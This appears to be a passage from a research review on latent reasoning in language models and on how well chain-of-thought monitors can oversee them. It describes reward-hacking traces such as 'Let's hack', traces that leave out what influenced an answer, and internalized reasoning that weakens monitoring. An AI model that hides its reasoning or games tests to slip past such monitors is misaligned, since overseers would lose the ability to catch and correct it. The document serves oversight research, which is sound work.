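Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had earlier found that filler improved accuracy in commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, his tasks were harder, and accuracy rose smoothly as the filler got longer.

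The type of filler can matter more than the amount. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on three artificial tasks. Every kind of filler helped on a variable-counting task, but none helped on an arithmetic task where accuracy was near zero. On four-digit multiplication, where the model scored 90.6%, Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 percentage points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced accuracy almost to zero. The Fibonacci numbers also add positions, so something else about the word lists must have disrupted the model. Written steps still worked better than filler.

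*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science. Smaller models tended to gain the most. These tests depend heavily on recall, so some of the improvement may come from changes in how the models respond to the prompt rather than from extra reasoning. Using more than 64 padding tokens, which normally only fill empty space, severely reduced accuracy in most of the models.

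Repeating the question also adds text without adding information, but it lets a model process the question again with all of it already in context. With Yu's reversed equations, the second copy of A = B − 1 would come after E = 8, so the model could start working out the values before reaching the end. A gain from repetition could therefore come from a more convenient order as well as from extra positions.

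### Cutting a written solution short

A model that writes out its reasoning may be able to give the answer before it finishes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, using three Qwen models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They had each model write a full solution, kept only the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of it, and made the model answer immediately.

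One study used 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages and translated problems from the AIME mathematics competition. In English, French and Chinese, the largest model solved around 20% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt without seeing any of its solution. Accuracy rose steadily as it saw more of the solution.

To exclude answers that the model could simply copy, Liu and colleagues calculate a latent reasoning score:

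score = ∫₀¹ *a*(*r*) · (1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*

Here *r* is the fraction of the solution kept, *a*(*r*) is the accuracy at that point, and *g*(*r*) is the share of correct cases in which the text already contains the answer. If a model is right in 60% of cases with half the solution kept, and the text already contains the answer in a quarter of those correct cases, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

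| Model size | GSM8K, English | GSM8K, Chinese | GSM8K, Swahili | AIME, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 14 billion | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 32 billion | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The score fell sharply on the competition problems and was lower in languages with less training text. But the score isn't adjusted for how many problems the model can solve with its full solution, so it also falls when a model is worse at mathematics in Swahili. The largest model's accuracy, averaged over all the cuts, was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. Dividing its scores by these averages gives 71% for English and 79% for Swahili, so there is no sign that correct answers depended more on having the answer in the text in Swahili than in English.

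The score also counts finishing a partly written calculation as hidden reasoning. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a solution might stop after calculating that there are 96 cookies for 16 people. The answer, 6, isn't written yet, but the model needs only one division to get it. Only the results where the model sees none of the solution measure how well it answers directly without help.

A model that can do a lot without writing may still get a low score. Nemotron-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 0.11 in English on GSM8K, although its average accuracy was 0.88. It often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its solution and then kept checking it, so most of its correct answers didn't count towards the score.

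A model may also change an early correct answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures a model's chance of success from different points in a written solution and finds long stretches without progress and some sharp drops. It also finds that a weaker model can benefit from the first 20% of a stronger model's solution, so the text can contain useful work long before it contains the answer.

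### Remembered answers

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models may have seen its questions and answers in training. To check for this, Liu and colleagues took problems that a model had solved without written steps in at least one of ten attempts, changed one number in each, and gave the model ten attempts at each altered problem. In English, the largest model repeated the old answer at least once on 32% of the altered problems when answering directly and on 20% when writing out its steps. About 10% of the changes did not affect the correct answer, so these figures somewhat overstate memorization.

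Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalculate. However, the test checks only whether a model repeats the old answer, so a model that gives a different wrong number also passes. Their other test is better evidence that the models don't rely on memorized wording. When they rephrased the English problems without changing the numbers, the largest model still got 81% right in ten attempts without written steps. But it could have recognized the same problems in different words.

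### What a model can do and what it does

The model got only about a fifth of even the easier problems right before it wrote anything, so the results don't support Liu and colleagues' general suggestion that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. Forcing the model to answer early measures what it can do without more text. When allowed to write, it might still do the same calculation in its hidden states, or it might use the text to do it.

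The effect of written steps also depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 2 9B got 87.4% on questions about anachronisms without written steps and 87.8% with them. On logic problems, written steps raised its score from 65.4% to 89.6%. On the anachronism questions, the steps may do little more than justify an answer the model would have given anyway, but the model needed them to solve many of the logic problems.

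## What the hidden steps contain when researchers look inside

A model that has internalized its written steps might still carry them out in its hidden states. It might instead use a different procedure, or a shortcut that works only on problems like those in its training data. All three can produce correct answers on familiar problems, so researchers look for intermediate results inside the model and test how changing them affects the answer.

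### Values that can be read and values that are used

A probe or the logit lens can show that a hidden state contains an intermediate result, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers replace the hidden state with one from a different problem and check whether the answer changes to match the new state.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, ran both kinds of test on a three-layer CODI model with six continuous thoughts. Each problem is a list of numbers. The model starts with the first number, and at each step it multiplies by the next one, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

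*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ · *x*ₜ + 1 (mod 50)

For the list 6, 9, 4, the first step gives 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the second step gives the answer, 21. For the list 3, 4, 4, the intermediate value is 13 and the answer is 3.

Probes read the intermediate value almost perfectly from all six thoughts. Liang and Pan then paired problems like these two, whose last number is the same but whose intermediate values differ. They ran one problem and swapped in a single hidden state from the other. If the model uses that state, its answer should change from 21 to 3. Swapping the first thought produced the other problem's answer in 80.1% of cases, and swapping the second did so in 71.5%. The rate was 0.5% for the fifth thought and zero for the sixth, even though probes could read the intermediate value from both.

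The later thoughts may still have been spare copies. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from reading anything in the hidden phase, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Accuracy recovered to 97% when the answer position could read only the second thought, 80% with only the fourth, and 28% with only the sixth. Changing one copy has little effect while others are intact, so a swap that leaves the answer unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it.

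### Multiplication by another route

Bai and colleagues examined how their two-layer network multiplies four-digit numbers after Stepwise Internalization. Let *a*₀, *a*₁, … and *b*₀, *b*₁, … be the digits of the two numbers, starting from the units. The running total behind answer digit *k* is

*t*ₖ = (sum of all *a*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + *r*ₖ₋₁

where *r*ₖ₋₁ is the carry from the digit before. The answer digit is the last digit of *t*ₖ, and the rest is carried. For 12 × 34, *t*₁ is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the tens digit is 0 and the network has to carry 1.

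The network spreads this work over its two layers. Attention heads are components that let one position read from others. In the first layer, each head reads one pair of digits, one from each number, and stores the result at the current position. In the second layer, heads read from the positions that hold the pairs needed for the next answer digit. For example, the hundreds digit depends on *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂. The network stores the first of these at the position of *b*₀ and the other two at the position of *b*₂. It reads most of the information for the carry from the position of the first answer digit.

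A first-layer attention head adds a vector for one digit to a vector for the other. The sum identifies the pair of digits, and a later part of the network has to compute their product from it.

The written steps in the training examples multiply the whole first number by one digit at a time, but the network handles pairs of digits side by side and combines them in a tree. If *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* is right that the one-line format causes much of the difficulty, the tree partly serves to bring together digits that the format separates.

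The directly trained network lacked these links. Bai and colleagues changed single digits in the question and found that the middle digits of the network's answer didn't depend on the earlier digits as they should. Probes also recovered *t*ₖ much less accurately from its hidden states. After the network learned the outer digits, all the remaining feedback came from the four middle digits, but the errors on those digits stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled on a solution without the long-range links and couldn't improve it by small changes.

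In its final hidden states, the internalized network also arranged the digits like the corners of a pentagonal prism. Even digits formed one pentagon and odd digits the other, and each digit sat opposite the one that differs from it by 5. A circular layout suits calculations that keep only the last digit, where 0 follows 9. The directly trained network showed no clear pattern.

The account of where the network stores each pair is based on attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems, which are less direct evidence than swapping hidden states would provide. The account gets some support from the earlier finding that a network can learn multiplication without written steps if training also teaches it the running totals.

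### One step after another through the layers

Yu found something closer to the original steps in the Mistral 7B model that had internalized its reasoning on GSM8K. The test problems were the short chains of equations from the previous section. Yu trained a separate probe for each layer and each step, using the hidden state at the last token before the answer.

In Mistral, the values appeared in order, and each one started to become readable once the previous one had. The second value's readability began to rise sharply at layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the last two values did not become readable by the final layer, which fits the model's 4.8% accuracy. When Yu reversed the equations, the probes found only the starting value.

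Yu only prompted Qwen2.5-72B to answer directly, and got a different result. The probes detected the starting value and the final answer, but when there was more than one intermediate value, they detected hardly any of them. Yu suggests that Qwen relies on experience to guess the answer.

Qwen's 65.2% on five-step problems is hard to explain by guessing. Each of the five values can be anything from 0 to 19, which makes 3.2 million possible problems, far too many to memorize. Qwen may have worked out each value while reading the equations and stored it at that point in the text, where Yu didn't probe. Liang and Pan saw this in a small network trained without steps, where each intermediate value became readable at the next number in the list. Yu's results therefore show that prompted and internalized models organize the work differently, but they don't show that the prompted model skips the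 steps.

### Why longer chains leave fewer traces

On lists that needed three steps, Liang and Pan's CODI models usually formed both intermediate values in order, though not in every training run. On lists that needed four or more steps, even 31, probes could reliably find only the last one or two intermediate values. Training with up to 20 hidden thoughts instead of six didn't make the models track more of the steps.

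Liang and Pan explain this by how much each step forgets. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so most of what came before no longer matters. A step merges values like this whenever its multiplier shares a factor with the modulus *m*, the number they divide by. The probability that none of the last *k* steps merges anything is

*u*^*k*, with *u* = φ(*m*) ÷ (*m* − 1)

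where φ(*m*) counts the numbers below *m* that share no factor with it. For *m* = 50, *u* is 20/49, or about 0.41, so there is only a 7% chance that the last three steps all keep everything. A model can often get by with the last few numbers and a rough summary of the rest.

If *m* is prime, no step merges any values and the whole history matters. CODI did very badly there, as these accuracies for lists of up to 32 numbers show:

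| Modulus | No-CoT | CODI | Explicit CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| 47 (prime) | 2.1% | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 46 | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 49 | 8.5% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| 50 | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100.0% |
| 48 | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

The results for 46 and 49 suggest that the amount of merging matters more than whether the modulus is prime. Only multiples of 7 merge any values with 49, and almost every merging step with 46 merges values only in pairs. Liang and Pan saw the same behaviour when they replaced the arithmetic with fixed lookup tables, only some of which merged values.

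Tsilivis and colleagues also found prime moduli harder, but their counters only add, and addition never merges values. Their result needs a different explanation.

### Reading the arithmetic in word problems

For a school word problem, researchers can check whether the thoughts match the steps of a known solution. Suppose Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The steps to find her total time are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In one Coconut model, the tokens closest to the thoughts included 30, later 40, and finally 70.

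In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) automated this check for Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 Small and a billion-parameter Llama. They took the ten most likely tokens for each thought and searched for a complete solution in which every number comes before the result that uses it. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found the dataset's own solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. The share rose to 65% when they accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when numbers from the question could also serve as inputs.

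The other three models reached 65% to 71% under the loosest rule, but only 8% to 17% without the numbers from the question. Their thoughts mostly contained results, not inputs. When the models answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases. The search was selective, matching unrelated solutions only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five to choose from.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions without knowing the right one beforehand, and checked each step by changing the question. For example, if Carmen takes 11 minutes per crossword, the 30 in the thoughts should become 33. They tested Coconut on GPT-2 with 460 suitable problems. In 93% of its correct answers, they found a solution in which every step passed at least one of three such checks. In 67%, every step passed all three. The rate was much lower for wrong answers. This is good evidence that the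 thoughts follow the calculation, but the checks change the question rather than the thoughts, so they don't show that the answer comes from the thoughts.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model, a GPT-2 that followed Coconut's curriculum but had pause tokens in place of the continuous thoughts, as Hao and colleagues had done. Intermediate results were readable more often in this model than in CODI, even though it scored only 26.4% on GSM8K, compared with 41.8% for CODI. In every model they tested, the match between a thought's position and the corresponding step also weakened sharply as the solution went on.

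They then removed the thoughts from the trained models:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Pause tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |

Coconut and CODI clearly depend on their hidden thoughts for word problems, but Coconut's drop to 7.7% without them overstates how much they contribute. Coconut wasn't trained to answer without its thoughts, and a GPT-2 that was trained to answer directly gets about 17%.

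In the last row, removing the thoughts unexpectedly helped. The altered curriculum kept mixing in examples from other stages, which may have included fully written solutions. Without its thoughts, the model may have gone back to writing out its steps. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of explicit CoT.

Aswal and colleagues also gave each model a question with a different answer, then restored the hidden states from the original question. For Coconut and CODI on GSM8K, restoring all the thoughts together recovered the original output better than restoring the question did. Restoring single thoughts had only a small effect. Together with the removal test, this is the best evidence that the vectors contribute to the models' answers on these problems.

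### The case for parallel search

The removal test gives the opposite result on ProsQA, the logic test on which Hao and colleagues claimed that Coconut searches several branches at once. Zhu and colleagues proved that a continuous thought could support such a search. As evidence that Coconut does search this way, Hao and colleagues measured the probability of each possible next category after one or two thoughts. The probability was spread over several categories at first and then narrowed towards those that lead to the right answer.

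Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the hidden phase early on ProsQA and ProntoQA. The models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden thoughts as with all six, while explicit-CoT models needed 47% to 98% of their written steps before their answers settled. They then used the same data to train models that could answer directly, with written steps or with hidden thoughts. Coconut did equally well with and without its thoughts, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 points. The advantage over ordinary no-CoT models therefore most likely came from the training, as Hao and colleagues' own variants had already suggested.

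Aswal and colleagues found the same spreading and narrowing of probability in their pause-token model, which has no continuous thoughts to search with. Altering Coconut's curriculum reversed the pattern, even though that model still fed its thoughts back as input. The probability also went mostly to categories on the way to the right answer, whereas a search should keep some probability on dead ends for a while. On ProsQA, the thoughts barely changed after the first one, and copying the previous thought predicted the next about as well as any rule the researchers could fit.

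*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested continuous thoughts with causal and adversarial methods. Aswal and colleagues summarize this line of work as finding that models remained accurate when researchers disturbed or removed the thoughts, which suggested that the models were using shortcuts.

Aswal and colleagues dispute that the thoughts are simply unused and conclude that their influence is a matter of degree. They found the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive and amplified them by up to 100 times. On ProsQA, this changed Coconut's answers significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. As they acknowledge, such large changes can push a model far outside its normal range, so the result is stronger evidence that the thoughts can affect the answer than that they normally do.

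The models may not need to search because ProsQA problems take three to six links, and a 12-layer model could follow that many while it processes the question. A better test of parallel search would use graphs too deep for a single pass and include a pause-token model trained on the same curriculum.

### Larger models

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for continuous thoughts. They trained Coconut and CODI on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and conclude that the thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of written steps, and that researchers can steer these thoughts. After they trained a simple linear map, the thoughts closely resembled the hidden states of a model writing out its steps.

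Their own interventions give weaker support:

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Nudge an early thought towards the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace all the thoughts with another problem's | 2.5% |
| Replace the written steps with another problem's | 95.0% |

The nudge shows that the hidden thoughts can influence the answer. But if they carried the plan for solving a problem, replacing them with another problem's thoughts should ruin the answer, as replacing written steps does. After the replacement, the output moved towards the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, about what one would expect if it were equally likely to move either way, and the average change in the correct answer's probability was small. Chang and colleagues describe the replacement as a successful transfer of a plan on the basis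 of the 48.3% figure.

They also used what they had learned to edit thoughts while the models were answering, which raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points across four tests. For Coconut on Qwen3-8B, every method's reported test scores are identical to its scores on the validation problems used to tune the edits. The tuning may therefore have used the test problems, which would inflate the gains.

These results differ sharply from Liang and Pan's, where swapping in one early thought from another problem usually changed the answer to that problem's answer. Model size may be part of the reason. A three-layer network has few other ways to carry an intermediate value, while a model with billions of parameters may solve much of a word problem while reading it. Hao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama gained only 1.4 points from Coconut, which also suggests that larger models need the vectors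 less.

Model size can't explain everything, because even GPT-2 needs its thoughts on GSM8K but not on ProsQA, a difference that comes from the task. The methods also measure different things. Removing thoughts tests whether a model can work without them, swapping them tests whether their content determines the answer, and amplifying them tests whether they could affect it at all. Chang and colleagues don't say which model produced their intervention figures, so nobody can yet separate the effect of size from the effects of task and training. Running the same swaps on one task with models of several sizes would help.

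## What overseers get from a readable reasoning trace

Anyone can read a written trace, whereas reading hidden states takes special tools and often gives results that are hard to interpret. People who supervise a model, and the programs that help them, can use its trace to check work when the result is too hard to judge, to notice what the model intends before or while it acts, and to find out afterwards why something went wrong.

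### Checking work one step at a time

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the non-profit research lab Ought, contrasts outcome supervision, which rewards good results however the system gets them, with process supervision, which rewards sound steps. For example, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space because they understood each part and the plan that joined them, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. Ought argues that tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead need process supervision, because nobody can wait for the outcome. Process supervision also removes the incentive to game the measure of success.

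To supervise the steps, people need steps small enough to judge. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses that name for splitting difficult reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. One of the lab's examples is the question of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. Here is a hypothetical tree of subquestions for it, with answers in italics:

- Would iron supplements make me less tired? *Yes.*
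  - Does study A apply to me? *Yes.*
    - Who took part? *People with low iron.*
    - What is my iron level? *Normal.*
  - Was study A a randomized trial? *Yes.*
  - What did study A find? *Less tiredness.*

A reader without medical training can spot the mistake. Study A tested people with low iron, so it may not apply to someone with a normal level. If a developer trains a model on only the top question and its answer, the model outputs only "yes". A reader can't tell from that answer whether the model compared the iron levels, relied on another study or repeated a common belief. The amplification experiments described earlier discard their trees in this way, and a model that has internalized its steps also gives only an answer.

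Developers can hide some of the reasoning and still keep a readable tree of subquestions and answers. Ought describes a search engine in which separate networks learn to answer subquestions, such as whether a source is trustworthy. People can read each network's answer without seeing how the network reached it. However, developers can usually improve the final result by training all the networks together, and the parts then lose their clear, separate meanings. Deng and colleagues' emulator lost its readable states in this way.

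A supporter of direct answers can reply that people could still work through a random sample of questions by the slower method and compare the results. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano proposes a similar arrangement for automated decisions. The system consults a person with a small probability, such as 0.001%, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would say. One person could then oversee a great many decisions and think carefully about the few they were consulted on.

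Sampling works well for common errors. If a fraction *f* of the answers is wrong, the chance that *n* checks find at least one error is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Checking 100 answers has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one error if one answer in 20 is wrong, but only a 9.5% chance if one in 1,000 is wrong. A sample can therefore give a good estimate of ordinary reliability and still miss a rare disaster. The model also mustn't be able to predict which answers people will check. The slower method shows one good way to reach an answer, which may not be how the model reached it.

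Checking steps can also make a model more capable. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on each step led to significantly better performance on competition problems than feedback on final results, even when performance was judged by final results. But Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to write approved steps may make its text a less accurate record of how it decides. The trace could then be less useful for noticing bad intentions.

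### Noticing intent

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer or act, and developers train them largely by rewarding the final result. If training doesn't reward or penalize the trace itself, it puts little pressure on the model to make the trace look harmless. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting a flaw in a test, or wrote that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. A monitor, usually another language model, can read such a trace and block the action or pass it to a person.

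A model may write such things out of habit, and further training could change the habit. The more ambitious argument is that for some tasks the model has no choice:

1. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to outside computers, probably require long planning.
2. Long planning requires working memory, a place to keep intermediate results.
3. In an ordinary transformer, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text.
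4. Models learn to write from human text, so by default people can understand what they write.

Korbak and colleagues don't claim that a readable trace guarantees safety. Some harmful actions take little thought, especially once people trust models with important tasks. Even a long plan may reveal nothing about its purpose, because a model could decide to attack within a single forward pass and use hundreds of written steps only to work out how.

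Internalization weakens the third step of the argument because it lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down. Looped layers and continuous thoughts weaken that step further.

### Monitors with and without the trace

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much the trace helps, using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. They come in three types:

- **Intervention** evaluations change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model.
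- **Process** evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and ask which solution the model used.
- **Outcome-property** evaluations ask whether the model's behaviour has a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task, that researchers can establish independently.

Monitors saw the trace alone, the actions and answers alone, or everything. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the score, called g-mean²:

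g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of other cases left alone)

A monitor's score is the share of cheating it catches multiplied by the share of honest work it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 20% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it also flags all the honest work.

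In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers. With o4-mini, a small reasoning model, letting the monitor think longer helped more when it could read the trace. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether models change their judgements to please the user.

This comparison measures what monitors lose when they can't see a trace that the model still writes. A model that had internalized its reasoning might act differently, so its overseers could lose more or less than the comparison suggests.

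OpenAI also trained a family of models with a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model required more computation and gave up a little capability, a tradeoff the researchers call a monitorability tax. Internalization is meant to do the opposite, shortening the text and moving more work into each pass. But the researchers trained each model only once, and one model didn't fit the trend.

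### Traces that leave out an influence

Monitoring of this kind is limited by the information in the trace. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a hint or bias could strongly change a model's answer, yet the model rarely mentioned it in the trace. Emmons and colleagues (2025) replied that the models in such tests didn't need their traces. A model that can answer at once may use the trace to justify an answer it already has. On harder tasks, the trace is part of the computation, so the reasoning is difficult to hide. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) repeats this argument, but adds that a change such as latent reasoning could end this advantage for monitoring.

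Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the reply in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid diagnoses from patient records. The researchers looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace, so the trace couldn't have been a justification for an answer the model already had. They then sampled many traces with one detail in the record, such as the patient's sex, and many with that detail removed.

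If the model is right with probability *p*₁ when it sees the detail and *p*₀ when it doesn't, the detail must have influenced at least this share of its right answers:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

If a model's accuracy is 50% with the detail and 40% without it, at least 20% of its correct answers with the detail depend on that detail. A monitorable model should mention the detail's influence in at least that share of those correct answers.

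The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never included either detail as a reason. These averages cover only cases where the detail raised accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, so they don't measure how often traces leave out influences in general.

The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry must influence the answer mostly while the model writes its trace, even though the trace doesn't mention them. To check whether the model instead used these details only at the end, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without one of them, stopped at the point where the model had settled on its answer, and added the detail to the record. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The details might slightly change many word choices, but the researchers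 leave the mechanism open.

So a model can need its trace and still leave out something that matters. This is weaker evidence about the dangers that worry Korbak and colleagues, because a slight bias can spread over many steps, while a plan to avoid detection may need its own long stretch of reasoning. Bürger and colleagues expect monitors to be able to catch that kind of extended reasoning. They think Emmons and colleagues probably tested it, and monitors caught nearly everything in those tests. Bürger and colleagues haven't tested their prediction on dangerous behaviour, since their own tasks were harmless, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters.

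### What each result supports

Part of the disagreement comes from treating faithfulness and monitorability as the same property. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a trace can give a monitor useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers need to test the two properties separately, and gives an example of each occurring without the other.

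In one study, a jury of three OpenAI models judged another model's analyses of possible security flaws, given the code, the reasoning trace, the answer and a reference solution. On 59 test cases, their verdicts were exactly right 42% of the time, while always voting "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, the analysis claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text both stop at the same character, but the jury accepted it unanimously. A human expert given the same information rejected it.

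The jury's failure doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful. Li and colleagues suppressed a direction in the hidden states linked to identifying a flaw, which changed 15 of the 59 verdicts. Suppressing random directions changed between 5 and 11. That suggests a connection between the written reasoning and the answer, though not a strong one.

In the other study, the prompt included a claim that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether the model had given in to this claim in all 22 selected cases, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the trace was informative. Seven attempts to find a specific place in the network that controlled the claim's effect failed.

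Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which links they have tested between the model's computation, its trace, its answer and the monitor's verdict. A conclusion is "licensed" if the evidence supports every link it needs, and only conditionally licensed if it rests on an untested one. In their second study, this would allow an overseer to use the monitor on similar cases, but not to present the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. The same approach helps with the other results:

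| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monitors do better with the trace | These monitors can use these traces to detect the tested behaviour | Whether the traces reflect the computation |
| Turpin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues: traces omit hints | A trace can leave out an influence on an easy answer | Whether a long harmful plan could stay hidden |
| Emmons and colleagues: models struggle to evade monitors on hard tasks | Hiding reasoning is difficult when a model needs to write it down | Whether small influences appear in the trace |
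| Bürger and colleagues: diagnoses depend on unmentioned details | Needing the trace doesn't guarantee that it mentions every important influence | Whether this extends to dangerous behaviour |

### Working out what went wrong

A trace that gives the wrong reason for a behaviour can still alert a monitor to it, but investigators usually need the right reason to fix the problem.

Investigators can tell which step C-MTP got wrong in the problem about Janet's eggs by reading its written tokens, but not from its answer alone. If CODI made a similar mistake, they would have only six vectors to decode.

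Traces can also reveal flaws in how a model is tested. Korbak and colleagues describe researchers reading them to find broken test software, memorized answers and models that recognized they were being tested. Any of these can make a test score misleading.

If the trace is too short, investigators can question the model while the original text is still in its context. OpenAI tried this with follow-up questions such as whether the model had meaningfully used a hint. The questions generally improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was brief. They helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not its new reasoning, so questioning a model that answers without a trace may be less useful.

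Investigators can also rerun the model with one detail changed to help find a cause, even without a trace. This shows how often the detail matters, but not whether it mattered on a particular occasion. In the example with accuracies of 50% and 40%, at least a fifth of the right answers depend on the detail, but Bürger and colleagues stress that the comparison can't identify which ones. For a single incident, the trace may be the only readable record of the model's reasoning. Its value also depends on whether investigators get the original or a developer's summary. Li and colleagues note that a summary may leave out doubts and changes of direction, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

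## Experiments in monitoring models whose reasoning is hidden

People who supervise a model with hidden reasoning can still read its answer, translate its vectors into words or train a probe on its hidden states. Researchers tested these methods in several experiments in 2026. In many of the experiments, they first trained the model to misbehave in a known way so that they could check whether a monitor was right.

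### Did the hint change the answer?

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether monitors can tell when a model has relied on a hint. For example, a problem might ask how many days John needs to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day. The model answers it once as written and once with an added sentence in which the user suggests that the answer is 60. The model relied on the hint if it answers 55 without it and 60 with it, but not if it answers 60 both times. The monitor sees only the run with the hint and must determine whether the model relied on it.

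The hint always gives the correct answer, because the use of a wrong hint would be too easy for the monitor to detect. A model rarely arrives at one particular wrong number by itself, so an answer that matches a wrong hint almost certainly came from the hint.

The experiment used four versions of a billion-parameter Llama model: no-CoT, explicit CoT, CODI and SIM-CoT. At first they responded to hints erratically. On GSM8K, CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer, perhaps because its training data had no such sentences. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all four models to follow hints. Afterwards, each answered at least 93% of questions correctly with a hint and did about as well as before without one. The researchers saved copies of the models during this training so they could test the monitors on both weak and strong reliance on hints.

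The experiments used two main kinds of monitor, both trained on labelled examples. The text monitor is a language model that reads the hinted question and any text the tested model produced. For CODI and SIM-CoT, it could also read decoded vectors, which are the ten most likely tokens for each continuous thought according to the logit lens. The activation probe reads the hidden states at the answer tokens.

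Each monitor's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random case with reliance as more suspicious than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The monitors were trained on problems like those in GSM8K and ECQA, but not on SVAMP or on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. The GSM8K and ECQA figures below come from subtracting the reported change in score from the reported score on the unfamiliar test, so rounding may put them off by about 0.01.

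| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No-CoT | Hidden states | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Explicit CoT | Steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Explicit CoT | Hidden states | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Decoded vectors and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
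| CODI | Hidden states | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
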